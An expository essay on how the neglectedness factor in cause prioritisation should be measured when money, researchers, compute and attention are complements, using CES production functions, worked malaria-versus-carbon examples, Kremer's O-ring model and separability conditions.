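# Measuring neglectedness when money, researchers, compute and attention are complements

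## How neglectedness is measured and why a single total is disputed

Neglectedness is a measure of how little money and effort a problem already receives. People who compare charitable causes use it to guess where one more donation or one more career would do the most good. They expect diminishing returns because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so those who come later get less done with the same effort. Analysts usually measure neglectedness by adding up everything that already goes into a field and reporting a single total, most often in dollars a year.

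One can accept that reasoning and still object to adding the resources into a single total. Money, researchers, computing power and public attention do different jobs, and a field can have plenty of one but too little of another. Because a total hides these shortages, a donor who relies on it might choose a small field with nobody to hire, and a researcher might avoid a well-funded field that is short of staff.

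### The three factors

Neglectedness belongs to the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, ITN for short. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, then adopted it. In that version the factors are three ratios:

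- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what a donor or a job-seeker wants to know. This quantity is split into three factors because most people find them easier to estimate than the whole.

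If solving a problem would save a million years of healthy life, and each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of it, then each 1% increase saves 1,000 years. In a field with $50 million a year, that increase costs $500,000, or $500 per year of healthy life. In a field with $5 million a year, it costs $50,000, or $50 per year of healthy life. Importance and tractability are the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the resource total.

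### Where 1/R comes from

Write R for the resource total. One more unit on top of R is an increase of 1/R, so neglectedness is simply one divided by the total. This much is arithmetic and holds for any problem whatever. The substantive assumption sits in the tractability term. Comparing fields by 1/R is only informative if tractability stays roughly steady as a field grows, and that happens when progress follows the logarithm of resources. In symbols, with p for the fraction of the problem solved and k and c as constants:

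p = k ln R + c, so the progress from one more unit is dp/dR = k/R.

Here k is tractability and 1/R is neglectedness. Every doubling of resources solves the same fraction of the problem, whether it takes the field from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. If each doubling solves 10% of the problem, an extra $1 million solves about 1.4% of it in a field that has $10 million and about 0.14% in a field that has $100 million.

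In a comment under his post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Thomas Kwa offers one model in which returns to spending are logarithmic. In this model, a problem is solved once spending passes some threshold, but nobody knows where the threshold lies, even to within several powers of ten. If it is about equally likely to fall within any given doubling of spending, each doubling adds about the same chance of success. Another commenter called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting guess to drop once something is known about the problem. Their example was the COVID vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the virus appeared. Going from $1 million to $2 million would still have achieved next to nothing, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to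 $200 billion would have achieved a great deal. Kwa also describes problems where returns do not diminish, such as paying people to haul a heap of rubbish out of a backyard, where each dollar removes about as much as the last, whatever the existing budget.

So 1/R is a fairly good default for a problem nobody understands. It also has a large effect on how causes are ranked in practice. Kwa points out that the scales 80,000 Hours uses span eight orders of magnitude for importance, six for neglectedness and four for tractability. He thinks tractability really spans only two or three for problems that people spend time analysing. If he is right, the ranking depends mostly on importance and neglectedness, and an error in the resource total will rarely cancel out.

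### People or dollars

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines neglectedness with the question: "How many people, or dollars, are currently being dedicated to solving the problem?" Its scoring table gives more neglected problems higher scores, with two points representing a factor of ten. Five of the table's seven rows are below.

| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
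|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |

The count covers only direct effort, meaning the work of groups that set out to solve the problem. The total for ageing, for example, excludes biomedical research that is relevant to ageing but has other aims. 80,000 Hours allows for such research in the tractability score instead, on the grounds that a field with much indirect help will gain less from a doubling of direct work. When 80,000 Hours has not searched thoroughly, it assumes that at least $1 million is already going to the problem.

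These scores can settle a comparison almost by themselves. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for factory farming, a ratio of more than 3,000, or about seven points. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another if its combined score is four points higher.

Reading across any row of the table gives an exchange rate. One full-time worker counts for $100,000 a year and one active supporter for $100, at every scale from a tiny field to an enormous one. When the columns disagree, the rule is to take the lowest score, because that column holds most of the resources. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a problem that receives $10 billion a year and has 1,000 full-time staff: the money dominates, and the score is 4. (By its own table $10 billion should score 2; the slip does not affect the rule.)

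In that illustration, the field with $10 billion and 1,000 staff has $10 million per worker, a hundred times the table's rate. A field with the same $10 billion and 100,000 staff would get the same score, so a researcher using the score to choose between them would conclude that they are equally crowded. Taking the larger of the two measures works only if fields combine money and people in roughly similar proportions, which the field in the illustration does not. When they do, spending and headcount may measure the same thing, because salaries come out of the budget, and taking the larger avoids counting it twice.

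Kwa also treats the unit as a free choice, so that replacing the dollar with a researcher-hour gives the value of adding researcher-hours. The algebra is right if the tractability term changes along with the neglectedness term. 80,000 Hours defines tractability by what a doubling of direct effort would achieve, which most readers will picture as doubling both money and staff. A new researcher adds only hours, so she needs to know what more hours would achieve if the field's budget, computers and public standing stayed the same. That may be much more or much less than her share of what a general expansion would achieve, and it will differ from the answer for a donor.

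### Substitutes and complements

Economists call the extra progress from one more unit of an input, with the other inputs unchanged, the input's marginal return. If a taxi firm has twenty cars and five drivers, a sixth driver would use one of the idle cars and raise the number of trips by about a fifth. A twenty-first car would sit unused with the fifteen others. The marginal return to drivers is therefore high and the marginal return to cars is about zero, but a single valuation of the firm's resources would be the same figure whether the firm was considering another driver or another car.

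Cars and drivers are complements because each is of little use without the other. Cars from two different makers are close to perfect substitutes because either will do the job. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures where. Suppose drivers' wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of a car, and a firm wants to run the same number of trips as cheaply as possible. It will use more cars per driver if it can, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. For a taxi firm, σ is near zero because spare cars can't replace a missing driver. With perfect substitutes, σ is infinite, and the firm switches entirely to whichever input does the work more cheaply. When σ is 1, known as the Cobb-Douglas case, the ratio rises by exactly 1% and each input's share of spending stays the same. From here on, "complements" means inputs for which σ is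 below 1.

Adding inputs together at a fixed rate assumes that σ is infinite. If $100,000 and one worker were interchangeable in every field, output would depend only on the sum, not on the mix. The sum can also be a usable measure when the mix is already well balanced and someone keeps it that way, but then one has to check the balance.

### Who raised the objection

The fullest statement comes from an anonymous post on the EA Forum with the (misspelt) title *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications*. Its author models a field as a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of results:

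u = A · f(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

The x's are inputs "like talent, money, political capital, ideas", and A is productivity, meaning how much the field gets out of given inputs. The result u might be the number of children who die before the age of five, or the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The author says the prevailing view is that each input has diminishing returns while each unit of result keeps about the same value, so fields with fewer resources are better places to work. The author thinks this is probably wrong. Even if returns to the whole field are constant or diminishing, one particular input can still be well worth adding, because its effect depends on how much of the other inputs is already there. A field with lots of money and little talent should therefore be described as needing talent rather than as "somewhat neglected".

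The core of this is sound, and it does not need strong complementarity. The author's numerical example, which compares malaria nets with carbon emissions, uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, where σ is 1, on the border of complements. The mix already matters at that value, and it matters more when σ is below 1.

The post is weaker as practical advice. It concludes that, other things equal, the most resources should go where the difference between inputs is greatest. But a difference between dollars and people has no meaning until someone picks an exchange rate, and a project can properly use much more of one input than another. A project that searches for asteroids with large telescopes will spend a great deal of money per scientist in any year, which doesn't show that it lacks scientists. The argument supports comparing marginal returns, and unequal quantities are at most weak evidence about those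 returns.

A second version of the objection is about people. It comes from a reader's reply to John Halstead's critique of the framework, which the EA Forum dates to 6 October 2019. Halstead himself wanted direct estimates of cost-effectiveness wherever they are feasible. The commenter wrote that the framework seems to assume that returns fall smoothly as more "homogenous" resources arrive, which suits donors better than workers because workers are less interchangeable than dollars. Problems need a portfolio of skills, so the commenter argued that people choosing a career should ask whether they can fill a gap, and that the overall tractability of general human resources is a poor guide to this.

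The anonymous author separates talent from money, and the commenter goes further by separating kinds of talent from one another. A field might have a surplus of theorists and no one who can run an organisation. A staff count doesn't show that, just as a dollar total doesn't show a shortage of staff. The contrast with donors is only half right. Dollars are interchangeable, but what the next one achieves still depends on whether there is anyone to hire with it. The donor's real advantage is that money can buy whatever is missing, if it is for sale and arrives in time.

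An EA Forum post of 28 January 2019, signed Joey, had also come close to this idea, recommending that people look at a problem's limiting factor instead of its scale. These are all arguments from first principles. Neither the anonymous author nor Halstead's commenter measured how well one input replaces another in any actual field, and how much the objection matters in practice depends on that. If σ were 20, for example, inputs would replace each other so easily that the total would mislead hardly anyone.

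### A different complaint: too little of everything

The objection about the mix is separate from the objection that a field can be so small that extra resources achieve little, though the anonymous author lists them together. Besides the point about talent and money, the author suggests that a larger field lets people specialise, and that universities may start to teach a subject only once it passes a certain size.

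*A cause can be too neglected* is a post about this second complaint. Its author had looked into baitfish, fish stocking and the rodents that people feed to pet snakes, and at first counted it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on them, but then saw how hard it would be to start. A new organisation has no earlier knowledge to build on, has to hire beginners without mentors to train them, and has to persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. A donor to suicide hotlines faces none of these problems, because experienced organisations already exist and can use the money immediately. The post calls this only a minor argument against new causes, since what people learn from trying them may outweigh the difficulties.

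This claim is about returns to scale, meaning how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. Returns are increasing if doubling every input more than doubles output. The objection about the mix concerns what happens when one input grows and the others stay fixed. Either problem can occur without the other. The taxi firm has constant returns to scale and no set-up cost, since twice the cars and twice the drivers make twice the trips, but a twenty-first car is still useless without another driver. Conversely, a field that used a single input would have no mix to get wrong, but it might still have to spend its first million before producing anything.

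Increasing returns and the mix of resources also call for different repairs. A better curve than 1/R can account for increasing returns. According to the EA Forum page, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replaced neglectedness in 2022 with "leverage", a factor for how existing work affects the value of additional work, which also covers constant and increasing returns. A commenter under *A cause can be too neglected* proposed a smaller change: calculate neglectedness for an investment of a stated size, because a large grant might get a field past its set-up costs when a small one would not. Both repairs can still measure resources as a single total. If the problem is the mix, no curve based on the total will fix it, because two fields with the same R can have entirely different uses for the next dollar. Another commenter on that post argued that benefit is unlikely to depend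 on the single variable "invested resources" and that one should list the concrete things success requires, such as newly trained PhDs or years for a message to sink in.

In a young field, a shortage of one input and a lack of scale often look alike from outside. A new organisation with no mentors is still setting up, and it also lacks one specific input, experienced people. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask what a single experienced hire would change. If the beginners around that person would become productive, the problem was the mix of inputs. If everyone would still be waiting for the field to reach a workable size, the problem is scale, and the field needs more of every input at once.

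## Calculating the marginal return to each input

The marginal return to any input a field uses is how much the field's output would change with one more unit of that input, such as one more experienced hire. Calculating it requires a list of the inputs and a formula that relates them to output. The list comes first because a mistake in it carries through every later calculation.

### Listing the inputs without counting anything twice

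When money is listed as an input alongside researchers and compute, it means only what is left after paying for them. Suppose a research group spends $5 million a year, of which $3 million pays twenty researchers, $1 million rents compute and $1 million goes to offices, travel and events. Its inputs are twenty researchers, $1 million of compute and $1 million for everything else. Listing the full $5 million alongside the researchers and compute would count the salaries and the compute twice.

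Official statistics make it easy to count salaries twice. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the standard international guide to measuring research, defines current spending on research as labour costs plus other current costs. The OECD also gives guidance on counting the same people by headcount and in full-time equivalents. Converting the headcount into dollars and adding it to the spending therefore counts their salaries again. The manual also puts payments to outside research staff under other current costs, so an analyst studying a field that relies on contractors should move those payments to the labour figure.

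Other inputs never appear in the field's budget. If a university pays a professor who spends half her time on the problem, the field gains half a researcher but its budget doesn't change.

Double counting also makes a marginal return impossible to define. A marginal return is measured with the other inputs held fixed, but if the money figure includes salaries and the labour figure includes the same staff, nobody can hire without changing both. A similar problem arises in company research when a firm's research staff and equipment also appear in its ordinary counts of labour and capital. Their normal return is then already attributed to those inputs, and the return estimated for research is only the excess above it. *The effects of double-counting and expensing on the measured returns to r&d* confirms that this interpretation is essentially correct when economists attribute to research the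 growth that ordinary inputs don't explain, so treating the excess as the whole return would undervalue research.

The units used for each input on the list also matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research at AI companies as a function of research compute and labour. They measure compute as a raw quantity in one version of the model, and as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models in the other. If research compute doubles while the compute needed to train the largest models quadruples, the raw quantity doubles but the number of such experiments halves. In their data, compute and labour look like substitutes under the first measure and complements under the second.

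A donor's money can be converted into a salary or a compute contract, but the conversion adds costs and delays. The calculations below leave it out and count only what money achieves without being converted into other inputs.

### The formula for output

The usual formula for combining inputs that partly replace one another is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

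F = A(Σ aᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is the field's output.
- xᵢ is the quantity of input i.
- aᵢ is the weight on input i. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
- A is productivity.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ carries the same information in a form that is easier to calculate with.
- Σ means "add this up over all the inputs".

The formula raises each quantity to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. This gives a kind of average of the inputs, which the formula multiplies by A. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and small quantities have the most influence on the average. At σ = 0.5, for instance, ρ is −1, so a quantity of 10 enters the weighted average as 1/10 and a quantity of 100 as only 1/100.

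According to *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the CES formula to economics in 1961, in "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency". Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, credits them with popularizing it, since Solow and Swan had both used it in 1956 and another economist traced it to a 1954 paper by Dickinson. The 1961 paper applied it to manufacturing industries in nineteen countries. Nobody derived the formula from how a charity or research field works, and its main attraction in those settings is that a single number, σ, describes how well the inputs replace one another.

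This simple formula is less suitable for three or more inputs because it imposes the same σ on every pair. Researchers and compute might replace each other fairly well while neither can replace public attention. An analyst can handle this by nesting formulas, first combining researchers and compute with a high σ and then combining the result with attention using a low σ.

### From the formula to a marginal return

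To find the marginal return to input i, let xᵢ grow slightly and keep everything else fixed. Write S for the sum in the brackets, so that F = A · S^(1/ρ). The chain rule gives

∂F/∂xᵢ = A · (1/ρ) · S^(1/ρ − 1) · aᵢ · ρ · xᵢ^(ρ−1)

The 1/ρ and the ρ cancel, and A · S^(1/ρ − 1) equals F/S. So the marginal return is

∂F/∂xᵢ = F · aᵢxᵢ^(ρ−1) / Σaⱼxⱼ^ρ

and dividing by F gives the proportional return:

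proportional return to input i = aᵢxᵢ^(ρ−1) / Σaⱼxⱼ^ρ

The proportional return to input i is the fraction by which output rises when the field gets one more unit of i. It replaces 1/R as the measure of neglectedness. If the fraction of the problem solved, p, follows the logarithm of output, F, so that p = k ln F + c, then one more unit of i solves a further fraction of the problem equal to k times the proportional return to i. Tractability is still k, but each input now has its own neglectedness figure.

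Multiplying the proportional return by xᵢ gives the input's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, use the same relation in their survey of research spending: the elasticity is the marginal return times the ratio of input to output. In the CES formula the elasticities of all the inputs add up to 1, because 1% more of everything produces 1% more output. Turned round, the relation is easy to remember:

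proportional return = output elasticity / quantity of that input

If a field has 200 researchers and its output elasticity with respect to researchers is 0.6, one more researcher raises output by 0.6/200, or 0.3%. For a given number of researchers, the field's funding affects this percentage only by changing the elasticity.

### Three special cases

| Case | σ | ρ | Output F | Proportional return to input i |
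|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 1 | A · Σaᵢxᵢ | aᵢ / Σaⱼxⱼ |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 0 | A · x₁^a₁ · x₂^a₂ · … · xₙ^aₙ | aᵢ / xᵢ |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | minus infinity | A · min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 1/xᵢ for the one scarcest input, 0 for the others |

With perfect substitutes and equal weights, the proportional return is 1/R, where R is the sum of the inputs. In this case, the resource total is the right denominator for any mix of inputs. Unequal weights act as exchange rates, like the $100,000 per worker in the 80,000 Hours table.

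The general formula is undefined in the Cobb-Douglas case, where ρ = 0, because it contains 1/ρ, but it approaches the product in the table as ρ approaches zero. The output elasticity of each input is then its weight, whatever the mix, so the proportional return is aᵢ/xᵢ, which doesn't depend on the quantities of the other inputs. If two fields have ten researchers each, but one has $1 million for other purchases and the other has $1 billion, an eleventh researcher raises output by the same percentage in both, even though one field's total resources are hundreds of times the other's. R is therefore the wrong denominator even at σ = 1, where the inputs don't yet count as complements.

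With fixed proportions, output depends only on the scarcest input. The weights drop out, so we have to measure each input in units that reflect the required proportions. For the taxi firm, the right units are one car and one driver. For a laboratory that needs three technicians per microscope, the right unit of labour is a team of three.

### A worked example with two fields

*A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* uses invented figures to show how much total and marginal returns can differ. One field distributes malaria nets with 100 units of capital and 10 of labour, and another reduces carbon dioxide emissions with 30 of each. Capital stands for money and what it buys. Both fields have Cobb-Douglas production functions with weights of 0.5 and a productivity of 100, and the anonymous author assumes that a unit of output is equally valuable in either field.

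Resources total 110 for malaria and 60 for carbon. One more unit of any input increases the total by 0.9% for malaria and 1.7% for carbon, so a standard neglectedness score would rank carbon higher for both donors and workers.

Output in the malaria field is 100 × √(100 × 10), or 3,162. Multiplying by aᵢ/xᵢ gives the marginal returns:

- malaria, labour: 3,162 × 0.5/10 = 158
- malaria, capital: 3,162 × 0.5/100 = 15.8
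- carbon, labour and capital: 3,000 × 0.5/30 = 50 each

The author calculates only the 158 and notes that it is the highest of the four returns, but a donor needs the other three. A worker adds about three times as much in the malaria field as in the carbon field (158 against 50), while a donor adds about three times as much in the carbon field (50 against 15.8). Choosing by the total would send both to the carbon field, which is the wrong choice for the worker. Proportional returns favour the same field for each as the figures above. A worker adds 5% in the malaria field and 1.7% in the carbon field, while a donor adds 0.5% and 1.7%.

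The worker and the donor each compared returns to a single input, labour for the worker and capital for the donor, so neither needed an exchange rate between people and money. A person would need one only if they could supply either input and wanted to know which would help the malaria field more, because 158 and 15.8 are returns to units that may cost very different amounts.

These returns are slopes, and they fall as people act on them. The first extra worker in the malaria field actually adds 154. If each unit of output stays equally valuable, workers should keep choosing malaria until it has 100 of them, when its return to labour has fallen to 50. If value instead follows the logarithm of output, they should stop when it has 30, where the proportional returns to labour in the two fields are equal. How value grows with output therefore matters to someone planning the careers of fifty people,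 though an individual can often ignore it.

### What changes when the inputs are complements

Now let σ be 0.5, so that ρ is −1 and the formula becomes F = 100/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), where K is capital and L is labour. In the malaria field, the denominator is 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.055, so output is 1,818. The marginal return is 165 for labour and 1.65 for capital. In the carbon field, output is still 3,000 and the marginal return to either input is still 50. The worker's advantage in choosing malaria has hardly changed, but the donor's money now does about thirty times as much in the carbon field as in the malaria field.

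The table below gives the malaria field's figures for five values of σ, with proportional returns in brackets.

| σ | Output | One more unit of labour | One more unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 5,500 | 50 (0.9%) | 50 (0.9%) |
| 2 | 4,331 | 104 (2.4%) | 33 (0.8%) |
| 1 | 3,162 | 158 (5%) | 15.8 (0.5%) |
| 0.5 | 1,818 | 165 (9.1%) | 1.65 (0.09%) |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |

Even at σ = 2, where the inputs are clearly substitutes, a worker does better in the malaria field and a donor in the carbon field. With perfect substitutes, each input adds 50 units in both fields. The carbon field's smaller total then gives it an advantage only for someone who thinks value follows the logarithm of output.

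The gap between the two returns follows a simple rule. With equal weights,

return to labour / return to capital = (K/L)^(1/σ)

The malaria field has ten times as much capital as labour, so labour's marginal return is 10 times capital's when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, and 100 times when σ is 0.5. According to the HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, John Hicks (1932) and Joan Robinson (1933) independently introduced σ to measure how the ratio of capital to labour moves with the ratio of their marginal returns.

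Complementarity also limits what one input can achieve. Unlimited capital would remove the 0.005 from the malaria field's bracket and leave the 0.05, which raises output from 1,818 to 2,000. A donation that bought only capital therefore couldn't raise output by more than 10%. Adding slightly more than one worker to the existing 10 would achieve the same gain, and doubling labour to 20 would raise output to 3,333, a gain of 83%.

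For any σ below 1, the ceiling depends only on σ and on e, the output elasticity of the input that stays fixed:

highest possible output / current output = e^(−σ/(1−σ))

In the malaria field at σ = 0.5, labour's elasticity is 0.05/0.055, or about 0.91, and the exponent is −1, so extra capital alone can raise output to at most 1.1 times its current level. At σ = 0.8, the ceiling is almost six times current output. The inputs are still complements, but a donor would run out of money long before reaching that ceiling. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ = 1, quadrupling capital doubles output.

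The same ceiling is central to the debate about AI systems that do AI research. Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let a company run more copies of it on the same computers, and those copies find still better algorithms, so labour can grow without limit while research compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, total research effort still can't exceed a fixed multiple of the compute. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the limit is twice the compute, measured in the model's units. Algorithms would keep improving at that limit, because effort determines how fast they improve, but adding ever more labour couldn't make the improvement explosive. It could still be explosive if each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier to find, but then a constant team of human researchers would also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider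 fairly implausible.

### Why the units and the starting point matter

The 10% ceiling in the malaria field depends both on σ = 0.5 and on the assumption that one unit of capital to one of labour is a well-balanced mix. If we measured capital in units ten times as large, the malaria field would have 10 of each input, and the carbon field would have 3 of capital and 30 of labour. With the same equal weights, malaria would then look balanced and carbon would look very short of capital, though nothing in either field would have changed.

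When the units change, the weights must change too, except in the Cobb-Douglas case, where only A changes because the weights are elasticities and have no units. At σ = 0.5, the weights on capital and labour must move from 0.5 each to about 0.09 and 0.91 to describe the same two fields. Economists use the term "normalisation" for choosing a unit for each input, and Embrey (2019) warns that it is less simple than it looks. Because the quantities depend on this choice, nobody can tell from them alone which input is scarcest.

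The way out is to start from a known point. Klump, McAdam and Willman, in *The normalized CES production function*, survey an approach that amounts to fixing the field's current output, inputs and elasticities and measuring every change from there. With a zero for current values and eᵢ for the current elasticities, the formula becomes

F = F₀ · (Σ eᵢ(xᵢ/xᵢ₀)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose an analyst somehow knows that the malaria field produces 3,162 today and that capital and labour each have an elasticity of 0.5. Today's marginal returns are then 158 and 15.8 whatever σ is, and σ affects only how quickly they fall as more of each input is added. Doubling the capital would raise output by 50% with perfect substitutes, by 41% in the Cobb-Douglas case and by 33% at σ = 0.5. Unlimited capital at σ = 0.5 would double output instead of raising it by a tenth.

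A single worker or a small donor needs the current elasticities but could manage without σ. Nerlove reports a similar result that Nelson calculated for a whole economy. In the United States between 1947 and 1960, capital grew about 3% a year faster than the labour force, yet assuming a σ of 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the predicted growth of output by only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Nerlove replied that σ can matter far more over long periods, or when one input grows much faster than the other. A foundation that plans to triple a field's budget in two years is in the second situation, so the ceiling is a real concern for it.

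Current elasticities are also hard to obtain. Hall and colleagues describe a shortcut for companies. If returns to scale are constant, markets are competitive and firms choose their inputs to maximise profit, each input's elasticity equals its share of total cost. This shortcut is unsuitable for a field suspected of having the wrong mix of inputs, because it assumes that somebody has already chosen the right one. If a unit of capital and a unit of labour cost the same, the malaria field devotes 91% of its resources to capital and 9% to labour. In the version of the field with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, however, the elasticities are 9% for capital and 91% for labour.

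### Whether only the scarcest input counts

With fixed proportions, the scarcest input sets the marginal return, and more of anything else is wasted. The malaria field then produces 100 × 10, or 1,000. Another worker adds 100, and another unit of capital adds nothing. People often say this about bottlenecks in general, but in the CES formula it is true only with fixed proportions.

The carbon field has 30 of each input, so in this case a worker who joins alone adds nothing, because there is no spare capital for her to use. A donor who gives alone also adds nothing, because there is no spare worker to use the money. If they arrive together, output rises by 100. Each of them could look up the marginal return to their own input, find zero and go elsewhere, even though the field could make good use of both together. The 100 can't be meaningfully divided between them, because removing either one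 loses all of it.

Valuing inputs one at a time greatly understates their combined return only when proportions are very rigid. At σ = 0.5, the worker and the donor each add 49 alone, which together is almost the full 100. Even at σ = 0.1, one of them alone adds 46. A field manager who believes that proportions are fixed should estimate what a matched set of inputs would add. For most other fields, valuing the inputs separately loses very little.

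Michael Kremer's O-ring theory sounds like a stronger version of the bottleneck claim. The O-rings were seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather at the launch made this one fail. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production as a series of n tasks. Each worker has a skill q between 0 and 1, the share of the product's full value that is expected to survive that worker's task. Expected output is

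y = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · nB

where k is capital, α is its output elasticity and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, if everyone performs perfectly. The skills multiply, so one weak step lowers the value of all the others.

If a product requires ten tasks, nine done with a skill of 0.95 and one with a skill of 0.5, it keeps about 32% of its full value. Raising the weak task to 0.95 increases that to 60%. Making one of the other tasks perfect instead adds only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if all ten tasks had started at 0.95. So improving the weak task helps by far the most, and leaving it weak nearly halves the gain from improving any other task.

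But it doesn't reduce their value to zero. The proportional return to improving a step is 1/q, which has the same form as the Cobb-Douglas return aᵢ/xᵢ. One bad seal does so much damage because the steps are multiplied together, which corresponds to a σ of 1, far from the σ of 0 that defines fixed proportions. A later model of development, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, but it claims only that a problem at one point can reduce output substantially when inputs are complements.

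In Kremer's model, a skilled worker adds more when the other workers are better, which is why the firms with the best staff bid the most for the next good hire. A skilled person therefore does the most good where the other steps already go well and her own step goes badly. That could easily be a large, well-funded field with one poor department. She would avoid it if she followed the usual preference for neglected fields and measured neglectedness by total resources.

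Kremer's model also assumes that two mediocre chefs or advertising copywriters can't replace one good one, whereas a headcount treats workers as interchangeable. Where Kremer's assumption holds, a field can have plenty of researchers and still be short of good ones, so the list of inputs should have a separate line for each kind of labour that other kinds can't replace.

The extent to which only the scarcest input matters depends on how scarce it is as well as on σ. With 100 units of capital, 10 of labour and σ = 0.5, the marginal return to labour is a hundred times that to capital, so for practical purposes only labour counts. With 15 units of capital and 10 of labour, the ratio is 2.25. Labour is still the scarcer input, but a donor who withheld money for that reason would forgo nearly half of what an extra unit of labour could add.

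## Checking whether one total is accurate enough

Spending figures are much easier to find than output elasticities, and the dollar total sometimes gives the right answer. This can happen when the inputs are related in a way that lets one quantity represent all of them, or when the people spending the money have balanced the inputs so well that the next dollar does equal good on any of them.

### When several inputs can count as one

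The simplest case is perfect substitution at fixed rates. Output then depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = G(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

The w's are fixed exchange rates, and G is any function that increases with the sum. Irving Fisher's *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices* gives the example of four grades of flour whose usefulness is always in the ratio 8 : 9 : 11 : 17. An eighth of a barrel of the first grade is as useful as a seventeenth of a barrel of the fourth, so a household can add up its flour in these units and ignore the grades.

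The total also has to use the right exchange rates between inputs. If a worker replaces $300,000 of other spending but the total counts her as $100,000, it can undervalue her by up to a factor of three, even if the inputs are perfect substitutes.

One quantity is also enough when the inputs always move together:

xᵢ = cᵢz for every input i, so that F(c₁z, …, cₙz) = g(z)

Here z is the scale of the work and each c is the amount of an input per unit of scale. Irving Fisher's example is a coat, with sleeves, pockets, buttons and the coat proper in the proportions 2, 4, 3 and 1. A tailor who always uses these proportions can count coats instead of parts. This holds for any value of σ, because it doesn't matter whether another mix would have worked. If a field always buys $50,000 of compute for each researcher it hires, its headcount and its compute bill give the same information.

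A donor or a worker who acts alone changes the proportions of the inputs. The total is accurate for a grant that expands every input at once, but it may be less accurate for a new researcher who brings no compute. Irving Fisher thought that such groupings represent the facts well only near the current equilibrium, and that few goods are perfect examples of either type.

The last condition, called separability, allows an analyst to group some inputs and keep others apart. Suppose a field uses researchers (x₁), compute (x₂) and public attention (x₃). The analyst would like to replace researchers and compute with a single quantity g, which one might call research capacity:

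F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = H(g(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Leontief (1947), in *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*, and in the companion paper *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables*, worked out when such a grouping is possible. The trade-off between the grouped inputs must not depend on anything outside the group:

∂/∂x₃ [(∂F/∂x₁) / (∂F/∂x₂)] = 0

If one researcher can replace $50,000 of compute when the public ignores the field, the same must be true when the field is front-page news.

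*The Measurement of Capital Aggregates* (Brown, 1980) illustrates the condition with two kinds of capital and some labour. With ten units of labour, three units of the first kind and one of the second produce 100, and so do two of the first and three of the second. If both mixes produce 200 with twenty units of labour, the two kinds of capital can be combined into a single number. If one mix then produced more than the other, no single number could describe the capital, because its value would depend on how much labour was available to use it.

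The economist Robert Solow, whom Brown cites, doubted that this condition often holds even roughly. It holds for brick and wooden buildings, but these are nearly the same thing. The trade-off between bulldozers and trucks probably depends on the amount of labour. In 1975, Berndt and Wood tested a much more common grouping, which separates capital and labour from energy and materials, and rejected it. Research fields have similar problems. A conference does little for a field of two researchers but may do a lot for a field of fifty. The trade-off between conferences and compute therefore changes with the number of researchers, so "all spending except salaries" isn't a proper group.

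Solow identified one case that favours using a single total, in which production has two stages. Different kinds of generators produce electricity, and workers then use the electricity to make something else. What the workers can make doesn't depend on which generator the power came from, so total generating capacity can represent all the generators. If researchers and compute produce findings, and the findings then need public attention to change a law, a single total can represent researchers and compute in the same way.

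But separability doesn't justify adding up dollars. It guarantees only that some index of the group exists. In Solow's example, that index is generating capacity, which may bear little relation to what the generators cost. In the CES formula, the ratio of the marginal returns to inputs 1 and 2 is (a₁/a₂)(x₁/x₂)^(ρ−1). This contains no other input, so any group of inputs passes Leontief's test at any σ, but the dollar total can still be badly misleading about each of them. When the group contains every input, the condition holds trivially and the index is output itself.

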